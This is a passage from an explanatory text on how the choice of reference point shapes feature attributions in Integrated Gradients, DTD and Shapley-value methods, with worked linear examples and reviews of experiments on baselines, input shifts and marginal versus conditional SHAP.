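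Sixt and Landgraf argue that DTD can justify any explanation when the root points depend on the input to each layer, because the attributions then contain a term for how the roots move, and the theory puts almost no limits on that term. This freedom is not unique to DTD, since on a linear function the choice of a single reference point already allows any attribution. But a user of Integrated Gradients can state the reference and let others judge whether the comparison is sensible, while layered DTD may have no single reference to state. Multiplying the layers of a purely linear network into a single list of weights before choosing a root fixes this problem, but a network with ReLU units has no such list that is valid for all inputs.

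## The view that a neutral reference point can be found

If the right choice of reference point can produce any list of attributions on a linear function, most reference points must be irrelevant to what a user wants to know. One response, which Sundararajan and colleagues share, is that an explanation should compare the input with an absence of information, not with another arbitrary input. They write that most deep networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral, such as the black image for object recognition.

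There is a good case for this view. Suppose a network gives a photograph an elephant score of 0.9 and a black reference image a score near 0. By completeness, the pixel attributions then add up to about 0.9, which is essentially the photograph's whole score. Because the black image contributes almost no score and no visible content, a reader can take the attributions as an account of the photograph alone, without knowing that the method made a comparison. If the reference were a photograph of a microscope, the attributions would partly reflect where the microscope was. A neutral reference would also make explanations comparable, because every analyst would use the same one.

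### Criteria for neutrality

A near-zero score isn't enough to show that a reference point is neutral. On a linear function, it fixes only the sum of the attributions. For deep networks, Sundararajan and colleagues raise the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to mislead a network. Someone could imperceptibly alter an image of a microscope so that its elephant score is zero. If that image were the reference, the attributions might contain traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to convey a complete absence of signal. They say random noise would work as well as a black image, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text networks, which represent words as lists of numbers called embeddings, they recommend an embedding of all zeros. It isn't a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant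 words small embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

Montavon and colleagues also describe the root point of DTD as neutral, but in a different sense. It should be a permitted input, as close to $x$ as possible, where the output is zero. In their example photograph, only the building is blurred and the trees remain visible, whereas a black image shows nothing. Requiring closeness also makes the adversarial problem worse, since the nearest image with a score of zero may look unchanged to a person.

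Which root is nearest also depends on the units. For the lender's score, $2x_1 + x_2 + 5$, the nearest-root rule gives income 80% of the total, because the squared weights are 4 and 1. If the lender records income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the weight becomes 0.2 and its square 0.04. Income's share falls to about 4%, although each applicant's score is unchanged.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define neutrality by how people use the model. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.) An output value $\alpha$ is neutral if it is the threshold at which the decision-maker's choice changes. If the lender approves applicants who score above 15, the reference should be an applicant who scores exactly 15. Each applicant's attributions then add up to the margin by which that applicant passed or failed.

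Infinitely many applicants score 15, so Izzo and colleagues add a condition they call fairness, which requires the reference to be equally favourable in every feature, relative to the population. Each feature takes the value that a fraction $p$ of the population falls below, or a fraction $1 - p$ if the feature's weight is negative. Their algorithm raises $p$ from 0 until the output reaches $\alpha$.

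Suppose that applicants' incomes range evenly from 20,000 to 80,000 and their years in the job from 0 to 12. The candidates are then $(2 + 6p,\ 12p)$, with a score of $9 + 24p$, which reaches 15 at $p = 0.25$. The reference is (3.5, 3), and the applicant at (4, 3) receives 1 for income and 0 for tenure. Using (5, 0) as the reference, which also scores 15, would have given −2 and 3, so the attributions depend heavily on the fairness condition. They also depend on the threshold. If the lender raises it to 18, the reference becomes (4.25, 4.5) and the attributions become −0.5 and −1.5. Izzo and colleagues present the link to the threshold as an advantage, since it ties the explanation to an actual decision. But the reference is then neutral only for a particular lender and a particular population of applicants.

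Their proof that such a reference exists covers networks with a single layer. For deeper networks they apply the procedure backwards through the layers, which leaves different hidden units with different references and fails in the same way as layered DTD. Take the network from the previous section with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and output $2x_1$. Let both features range evenly and independently from 0 to 1, and let the neutral output be 1.5. The procedure compares $x_2$ with 0.625 in $h_1$ and with 0.375 in $h_2$, so $x_2$ receives

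$$(x_2 - 0.625) - (x_2 - 0.375) = -0.25,$$

although the output doesn't depend on it. The cost of the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

As evidence, Izzo and colleagues report that only their reference made the classifier's confidence fall steadily to zero in all their data as they removed features. Part of this result follows from their setup, because they measured confidence by the size of the log-odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.5, and chose the reference so that the probability there was 0.5.

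### Features that equal their reference value

Suppose we accept that the black image is neutral. The formula $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ then gives zero to every black pixel, whatever its weight. This is the main defect of a fixed neutral reference, and a detector with two pixels is enough to show it. Let brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let a detector for killer whales compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2.$$

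It responds most strongly when the first pixel is white, like the patch behind a whale's eye, and the second is black, like its back. The input (1, 0) scores 1.

| Reference point | Score at the reference | Attribution of the white pixel | Attribution of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The black, white and grey references are all permitted images with a score of zero and no visible content, but they lead to different attributions. With the black reference, all the credit goes to the white pixel, and with the white reference, it all goes to the black pixel. With the grey reference, no grey pixel can receive credit, even though grey is the nearest root and may look like a fair compromise.

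Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show how the reference affects attributions for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and a reference of any other constant colour likewise misses the parts of an image in that colour. They also describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a reference of zeros, a blood sugar level of 0 would get an attribution of 0, even though it would be fatal.

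Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature whose value equals the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the method's inventors knew this and that it follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing features that should receive no credit. This reasoning holds as long as the baseline value always means "missing". But objects in a photograph can also be black, and with a black baseline the method cannot distinguish a black pixel that belongs to a whale from a missing pixel.

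*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) recommends putting every feature at the same distance from its reference value, because a constant reference overstates features far from it and understates features close to it. On a linear function, this makes the attributions proportional to the weights, as with the earlier reference one unit below the input. That reference gives the whale's white pixel an attribution of 1 and its black pixel −1, as if the black back were evidence against a whale. It also requires a reference value darker than black for the black pixel.

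### Alternatives to a constant colour

Sturmfels and colleagues compare four references that avoid a constant colour. Each has its own weakness.

| Reference | How to construct it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Give each pixel the permitted value farthest from its own | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred | Replace each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
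| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the permitted range | Gives little credit to pixels that match the noise by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to each pixel's own value | Gives little credit to pixels where the noise happens to be small |

Some of these weaknesses are easier to see with the linear formula. The maximum-distance reference compares a pixel of brightness 0.49 with white and one of brightness 0.51 with black. If both have weight $w$, they receive $-0.51w$ and $0.51w$, so two pixels that look identical get opposite signs. Blurring leaves the middle of a large black area black, so most of a whale's back would again receive zero attribution.

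A Gaussian noise baseline is centred on the input, so the average of $x_i - x'_i$ over many draws is zero, apart from the effect of keeping pixels within the permitted range. On a linear function, every feature's average attribution is therefore close to zero, however important the feature is. Averaging helps with uniform noise because it smooths out chance matches between the baseline and the input, but the user then has to choose a distribution instead of a point.

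Sturmfels and colleagues considered many baselines but did not conclude which was best. In their view, each baseline depends on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

### The input-shift experiment

Another difficulty with a reference of zeros comes from how a computer stores the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated it with two networks that differ only in how their input is encoded. (Saliency methods, which include attribution methods, highlight the important parts of an input.) The researchers trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 for the black background to 1 for white strokes.

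They constructed the second network without training it. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and then corrected the constants in the first layer. For a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and a shift $m$ added to the input, the new constant is $b - w \cdot m$. The unit then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is what it computed before. The two networks have the same weights, the same gradients and the same outputs for corresponding images, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should explain them identically, a requirement that they call input invariance.

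| Method | Explanation after subtracting 1 from every pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Same |
| Gradient times input | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients from the minimum pixel value | Same |
| DTD with a zero root | Changed |
| DTD with a root derived from the data's covariance | Same |

SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, behaved like whichever method it was applied to.

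A vector of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second, so Integrated Gradients from zero compared the digit with black for one network and with white for the other. On a linear function, this would change a pixel's attribution from $w_i x_i$ to $w_i(x_i - 1)$, a difference of $-w_i$ regardless of the image. The minimum pixel value moved from 0 to −1 along with the data, so it represented black in both encodings.

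Kindermans and colleagues then showed that the minimum-pixel reference can also fail. They added a checkerboard image to every input, instead of subtracting 1 everywhere, and corrected the constants again. The minimum is a single number, so the reference is a uniform image, which no longer matches the shifted black image. In the original encoding, this uniform image is a negative of the checkerboard. Every version of Integrated Gradients now produced a different explanation for the second network, in which the checkerboard was visible. Only DTD with the data-derived root was unaffected.

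Their last demonstration used a hand-drawn cat. They chose the attributions $s_i$ that they wanted for one image of a digit and solved for the shift:

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f / \partial x_i} - x_i.$$

Gradient times the shifted input is then exactly $s_i$. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible, and the explanations still showed a cat for every attribution method except DTD with the data-derived root. For a linear function, this is the same argument as the earlier proof that any attribution is possible, because a zero reference in the new encoding is the point $-m$ in the old one.

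### Moving the reference with the data

The experiment counts against Integrated Gradients if we treat the reference as a list of numbers, because the explanation changed although the numbers stayed the same. It does not count against the method if we treat the reference as an image, because the researchers changed the image when they kept the numbers and changed the encoding.

Suppose the reference moves with the data. The second network computes $f_2(z) = f_1(z - m)$, the input becomes $x + m$ and the reference becomes $x' + m$. The difference between input and reference is still $x - x'$. At each point of the path, the gradient of $f_2$ is

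$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_i}\bigl(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

Both factors in the formula for Integrated Gradients are therefore unchanged, and so are the attributions. The argument doesn't require $m$ to be uniform, so it also covers the checkerboard and the cat. Baseline Shapley values don't change either, because every mixture of input and reference produces the same output as its unshifted counterpart.

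This property was known before the experiment. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved a more general version, which also allows a change of scale, for a class of methods that includes the ones behind Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi call it affine scale invariance and illustrate it with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Kindermans and colleagues in effect converted the temperatures from one scale to the other but left the reference at zero degrees.

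The experiment shows that "use zeros" and "use the minimum value" are not definitions of neutrality, because the image each rule selects depends on the encoding. It doesn't reveal an inconsistency in Integrated Gradients. Analysts often standardise features by subtracting each feature's mean, and as Izzo and colleagues point out, a vector of zeros then represents the average input. A user who keeps a software default of zero could therefore switch from comparing an applicant with one whose features are all zero to comparing the applicant with the average customer, just by changing how the data are prepared.

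Kindermans and colleagues say that many of the methods would have passed if someone had first normalised the data to reverse the shift. They object that this fixes one known transformation and is not a systematic way to choose a reference. The objection is fair, because we can use the identity above to convert a reference from one encoding to another, but not to choose the reference we start with.

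Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, similarly argues that the comparison was unfair because the black reference shifted with the input while the zero reference stayed fixed. When Tan repeated the uniform shift and moved the zero reference by the same amount, the original explanation returned. Tan reports that moving the reference did not restore the explanation for a cross-shaped shift. This conflicts with the identity, which holds for every $m$. If the second network reproduced the first exactly and the reference moved by the same amount as the input in every pixel, the attributions would have to match up to numerical error. One of these conditions probably failed in the experiment, for instance because the corrected constants did not fully cancel the cross.

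### Neutral predictions

Tan also observes that "neutral" can mean uninformative to people, to the data or to the model. A black image seems empty to people, but it is highly informative to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan's proposal is to ask the model, by looking for the input at which its prediction is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

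$$H = -\sum_c P_c \log P_c,$$

which is highest when all the classes are equally probable. Because this criterion refers to the model's predictions and not to particular pixel values, it does not depend on which colour the encoding stores as zero.

Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which the labels depended on known features. Among references with the same value in every feature, those that gave the most accurate attributions were nearly the same as those with the highest entropy. The true explanation is unknown for MNIST, so Tan substituted a combination of several attribution methods. The best references were again close to the entropy maximum, or moved towards it. However, agreement with other attribution methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

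The maximum-entropy criterion also doesn't pick out a single reference point for the whale detector. If $f = x_1 - x_2$ gives the log-odds of a whale, the prediction is most uncertain wherever the two pixels are equally bright. Black, white and every shade of grey all meet the criterion, but they divide the credit differently. With two classes, maximum entropy means a probability of 0.5, which is the decision boundary that Izzo and colleagues use, and that boundary usually contains infinitely many points.

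Another approach is to learn the reference by optimisation. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) does this for Shapley values and reports that different starting values led to similar references, except in a few dimensions with several local solutions. The result is therefore stable, but the user still has to choose what to minimise, and the paper tries two objectives.

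Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, go further and do away with the prescribed input reference. Their method, Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference *prediction* in which each of the $C$ classes has the probability $1/C$. It then works as follows:

1. It computes the shortest path from the model's actual prediction to the even one, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions (the Fisher–Rao distance), and marks intermediate predictions along it.
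2. It changes the input in small steps so that the model's prediction follows these intermediate predictions.
3. It adds up the gradients of the class score along the resulting path of inputs, which need not be straight.

The last input on this path, $x_T$, replaces $x'$ as the reference input. The user does not select $x_T$, but the algorithm's settings determine it, and the attributions still add up to $f(x) - f(x_T)$, apart from numerical error.

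A linear classifier with two classes shows what those settings do. Let one class have score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the other have score 0, so that both are equally likely where $f = 0$. If we leave out the terms that FRInGe uses to keep images smooth, every step goes along $w$, because movement perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change the prediction and the method penalises unnecessary movement. A path that reaches the even prediction therefore ends at the nearest root, so FRInGe gives the same attributions as DTD's nearest-root rule and depends on the units of measurement in the same way.

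For photographs, Martino and Tschiatschek do use the smoothing terms, which penalise rough images and abrupt changes. These terms partly determine which of the many images with an even prediction the path approaches. Unlike a uniform shift of all pixels, the checkerboard that Kindermans and colleagues used as their second shift makes an image rougher, so it would probably alter these attributions too. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the path depends on how the input is represented.

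The path may also stop short of its target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the remaining gap, and is 0 for an even prediction and about 6.9 when the model assigns all probability to one of 1,000 classes. Without a limit on the size of the steps in pixel space, the average gap was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. A limit makes the sum of gradients more accurate but tends to widen the gap. When the gap is large, the explanation compares the photograph with an image for which the model's prediction is still far from even. The method is also slow, taking between 44 and 319 seconds per image on average, roughly 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

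Even the reference prediction is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the designer has divided the classes. If a classifier distinguishes cats, poodles and terriers, an even prediction gives dogs a total probability of 2/3, but merging the two breeds into one class lowers this to 1/2. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the reference prediction and the grouping of classes as "explicit design choices", and they suggest that a user could also choose a prediction that favours a particular alternative class. FRInGe therefore moves the choice of reference from the pixels to the predictions and the settings of the path. This is some progress, since most people find it easier to define an undecided prediction than an empty photograph. But the attributions still depend on which of many equally undecided inputs the algorithm picks, and a user has to look at $x_T$ to see what the photograph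 was compared with.

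## The view that the reference should come from the data

Several inputs seemed equally good as a neutral reference point, such as black, white and grey images for the whale detector or, for the lender, every applicant who scores exactly 15. An analyst who doubts that any single input is neutral can compare $x$ with the whole population. For the lender, the attributions then explain why an applicant's score differs from the average. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider this particularly interesting for outliers, whose outputs are far from the average.

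Sturmfels and colleagues give another reason in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. When we don't know a feature's value, we still know roughly which values are common, so we don't have to assume it is zero. Supervised learning already assumes that the training data and future data come from the same distribution, so we can use the training data to fill in missing values. We then no longer represent a missing blood sugar measurement with zero, a level that hardly any patient has.

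### Averaging over references

Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley version of this idea random-baseline Shapley. It draws a reference point $x'$ from the data, calculates the baseline Shapley values, and averages the results over many draws. This is equivalent to using the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over the references. A dummy feature gets zero attribution with every reference, so its average attribution is also zero.

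Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, do the same for Integrated Gradients and call the result Expected Gradients:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\, \alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here the reference $x'$ is a random data point, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the path from $x'$ to the input. Expected Gradients needs only one gradient per draw of $x'$ and $\alpha$, whereas calculating Integrated Gradients separately for each reference would need gradients along a whole path.

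Erion and colleagues penalised a network during training if, for example, neighbouring pixels had very different attributions, so they needed a method that took little computation. One draw per training example and step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 and found that the attributions approached completeness more slowly than those of Integrated Gradients with one reference.

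Expected Gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures for synthetic data with correlated features. Most differences were small. On one typical measure, Expected Gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the 18 measures as independent even though they all use the same kind of synthetic data.

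### The mean and the spread of the references

On a linear function, comparing an input with a whole dataset gives the same attributions as comparing it with the dataset's average. Random-baseline Shapley and Expected Gradients therefore both give feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$. Suppose again that the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 20,000 to 80,000 and between 0 and 12 years in the job. The mean applicant is (5, 6), so the applicant at (4, 3) receives −2 for income and −3 for tenure. These sum to −5, which is the applicant's score of 16 minus the average score of 21.

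For a linear function, averaging therefore doesn't remove the main defect of a constant reference. If the whale detector's two pixels each have a mean brightness of 0.5, averaging over the data gives the same attributions as using the grey image as the reference. The method can no longer miss a black whale, but any pixel of average brightness still receives zero attribution.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function $x_1 + x_2$ at the input (2, 2), where each feature is either 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is usually 2 and $x_2$ is usually 1, $x_2$ receives more credit, even though the function is symmetric in the two features and their values are equal. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because the attributions explain a deviation from the average, and a feature at its average value doesn't contribute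 to that deviation.

When the function is nonlinear, the spread of the references also matters. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has only one feature, so completeness determines its attribution at $x = 2$ under both methods.

| References, all with a mean of 0 | Average output at the references | Attribution of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 3 |
| −3 or 3, equally often | 9 | −5 |

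Correlation between features can also affect their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). If half the references are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the average output is 0.5 and each feature receives 0.25. Shuffling each column of the data separately makes all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally common. The mean and spread of each feature stay the same, but the average output falls to 0.25 and each feature's attribution rises to 0.375.

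Some variants of SHAP break the correlations between features by drawing each absent feature separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested Shapley variants with human analysts, who rated a variant of this kind the clearest, even though it makes unrealistic inputs more common. Their ratings may be a reason to present explanations in this form, but they aren't evidence that the attributions are accurate.

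### Marginal and conditional filling

Random-baseline Shapley draws values for the absent features independently of the present ones. Suppose a lender's applicant is 22 years old and the absent feature is years in the job. The method may draw 30 from an older applicant, which is impossible for someone aged 22. The alternative is to draw only from applicants who are also 22.

These are the marginal and the conditional versions of the Shapley value:

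$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The capital $X$ is a random data point. The marginal version is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". (The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) The two versions are the same if the features are independent. SHAP has been ambiguous from the start because Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional value function, then approximated that function with the marginal one.

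A model that uses only one of two correlated features shows the difference. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the formula for the conditional mean of normally distributed features. Here it reduces to $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = 0.8\, x_2$, so learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8.

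| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1 in both orderings and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). In the conditional version they are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4.$$

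The second feature receives 40% of the credit even though the model ignores it. The common formula cannot produce this result with any reference point, because the second feature's weight is zero.

To see where the formula breaks down, let $r_j(S)$ be the average value that fills in feature $j$ when the features in $S$ are present. For a linear function, switching on feature $i$ changes the value function by

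$$w_i\bigl(x_i - r_i(S)\bigr) + \sum_{j \notin S \cup \{i\}} w_j \bigl(r_j(S \cup \{i\}) - r_j(S)\bigr).$$

The sum measures how adding feature $i$ changes the values that fill in for the features still absent. In the marginal version, $r_j(S)$ is always the mean of feature $j$, so the sum is zero and only $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ remains. In the conditional version, $r_1$ is 0 when $x_2$ is absent and 0.8 when it is present. The second feature gets credit for this increase, and the first gets less because part of its value could already be predicted from the second.

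The methods therefore agree on linear functions only if the reference does not depend on which features are present. Layered DTD similarly loses this agreement because different hidden units use different reference points for the same feature.

If the model uses both correlated features, conditional attribution brings their values closer together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates the function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with every feature's mean at zero. Independent features receive 1, 2 and 3. If the last two have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear example in which the first feature determines the second but not the reverse. Respecting this dependency moves half of the second feature's marginal attribution to the first.

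### Credit for unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it violates the dummy property. Suppose fairness requires a model to ignore a certain feature, and it does. Conditional attributions may still give that feature a large share, which could lead an auditor to think the model is sensitive to it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from data on 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

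They also found that conditional attributions can be unstable. The most direct way to estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is to average the outputs for training examples that match the input on the features in $S$. If no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, such as blood pressure or body mass index, matching on a single feature leaves only the patient in question. The first feature in each ordering then receives the whole difference between that patient's output and the average output, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features received identical attributions. Counting close values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

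Their alternative is the baseline Shapley value, which they support with a uniqueness result. They prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, it is the only method with the following properties:

- completeness, linearity and the dummy property;
- affine scale invariance, so that a change of units doesn't change the attributions;
- symmetry, so that interchangeable features with equal values and equal reference values receive equal attributions;
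- demand monotonicity, so that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the function never decreases in that feature.

The printed corollary omits completeness, but the cost-sharing theorem it relies on includes that property. Completeness is necessary, since a method that always assigns zero to every feature has all the other properties.

This is an advantage over the usual appeal to Shapley's theorem, which concerns the value function $v$ and doesn't specify how to construct $v$ from a model. However, the result takes $x'$ as given, so it supports a way of calculating attributions but not a choice of reference. It doesn't exclude Integrated Gradients either. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a parallel result for that method, replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality. Under proportionality, if the function depends only on the sum of the features, attributions from a zero reference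 must be proportional to the feature values. When no single reference is compelling, they suggest random-baseline Shapley, which keeps the dummy property, linearity and demand monotonicity.

Janzing and colleagues reach the marginal version through causality. They distinguish the features of a person from the numbers that someone enters into the model. Income and savings may affect each other in the world, but typing a different income into the lender's form doesn't change the number in the savings field. The causes of the model's output are the entered numbers, and an analyst can set any of them while leaving the others alone. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of observing,

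$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning gives a different quantity, because observing a high income is also evidence about savings. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was itself the right quantity, and that approximating the conditional expectation more closely makes the software worse. Their argument requires no knowledge of how real incomes and savings are related, so it is hard to reject as an account of the model. But it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour on every combination of numbers matters.

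### Impossible inputs

Defenders of the conditional version object that the marginal version often evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten digit in which the marginal version has replaced some pixels with pixels from other digits, and the results don't look like digits. A neural network has not learned what to do with such images, so its outputs for them can be almost anything, and the marginal version averages over these outputs.

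Impossible inputs don't distort the calculation for a linear function with known weights, because the weights are the same everywhere. But they still affect which models receive the same explanation. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then have the same output for every input in the data. If both features have mean zero, the marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively, while the conditional attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for all three functions. Frye and colleagues describe conditional attributions as measuring dependence on the information in a feature, rather than the feature's place in the model's formula.

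They also use fairness to support their position. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. Marginal attributions could therefore hide a bias that remains in the predictions.

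Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will see credit for a feature the model ignores, while Frye and colleagues worry that an auditor will see none for a feature the model has replaced with proxies. Both can happen because a model's predictions can follow sex even if the model never reads the field for sex. An attribution of zero shows only that the model doesn't read the field, whereas a conditional attribution is evidence about whether the predictions follow sex. But a conditional attribution can't distinguish a proxy that someone built to replace sex from an ordinary feature that happens to correlate with it.

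Frye and colleagues' strongest experiment concerns outliers. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so those five were the known reason for calling a point an outlier. A detector identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. The marginal version was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two thirds at the highest noise, and the conditional version was wrong far less often. The marginal version mixed features from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers.

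Here the correct answer comes from how the data were generated, whereas two earlier comparisons took it from one of the definitions. Aas and colleagues simulated three normally distributed features and a linear model, and measured errors against exact conditional Shapley values. They found that the marginal version had larger errors than all their conditional estimates once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues found the opposite for linear models, on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones, but they measured errors against $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Each group showed that the other version calculates a different quantity, which the example with $f = x_1$ already shows.

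Conditional values are also harder to obtain, because the conditional distribution is rarely known. Aas and colleagues propose several ways to estimate it, including one that assumes a normal distribution and one that gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input. Using conditional values therefore also requires choosing a model of the data, and errors in that model carry over to the attributions.

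### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on what the user wants to learn, because the marginal version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data".

Their example of the first purpose is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict the log-odds of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to their means, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was certain in advance for this model, because resetting feature $i$ lowers the log-odds by exactly $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, its marginal attribution. The experiment is therefore better seen as illustrating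 what marginal attributions mean than as independent evidence for them.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the second purpose with a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they also credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. An unused feature should receive credit here because the biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than about one model of them.

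Part of this advantage depended on using the Lasso. When Chen and colleagues instead fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal attributions recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional attributions took six hours. A user who wants attributions to reflect correlations in the data can therefore get a similar effect by changing the model and keeping the simpler marginal attributions.

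*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measured how much one model's explanation can depend on chance by training 50 models on a standard breast cancer dataset and comparing their SHAP rankings. The perimeter and area of the largest tumour cells, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped order at a rate of 48%. Each ranking was faithful to its own model, but a researcher who trained only one model could mistake a chance result of training for a fact about tumours. Marginal attributions also credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the target and only cancel noise in other features.

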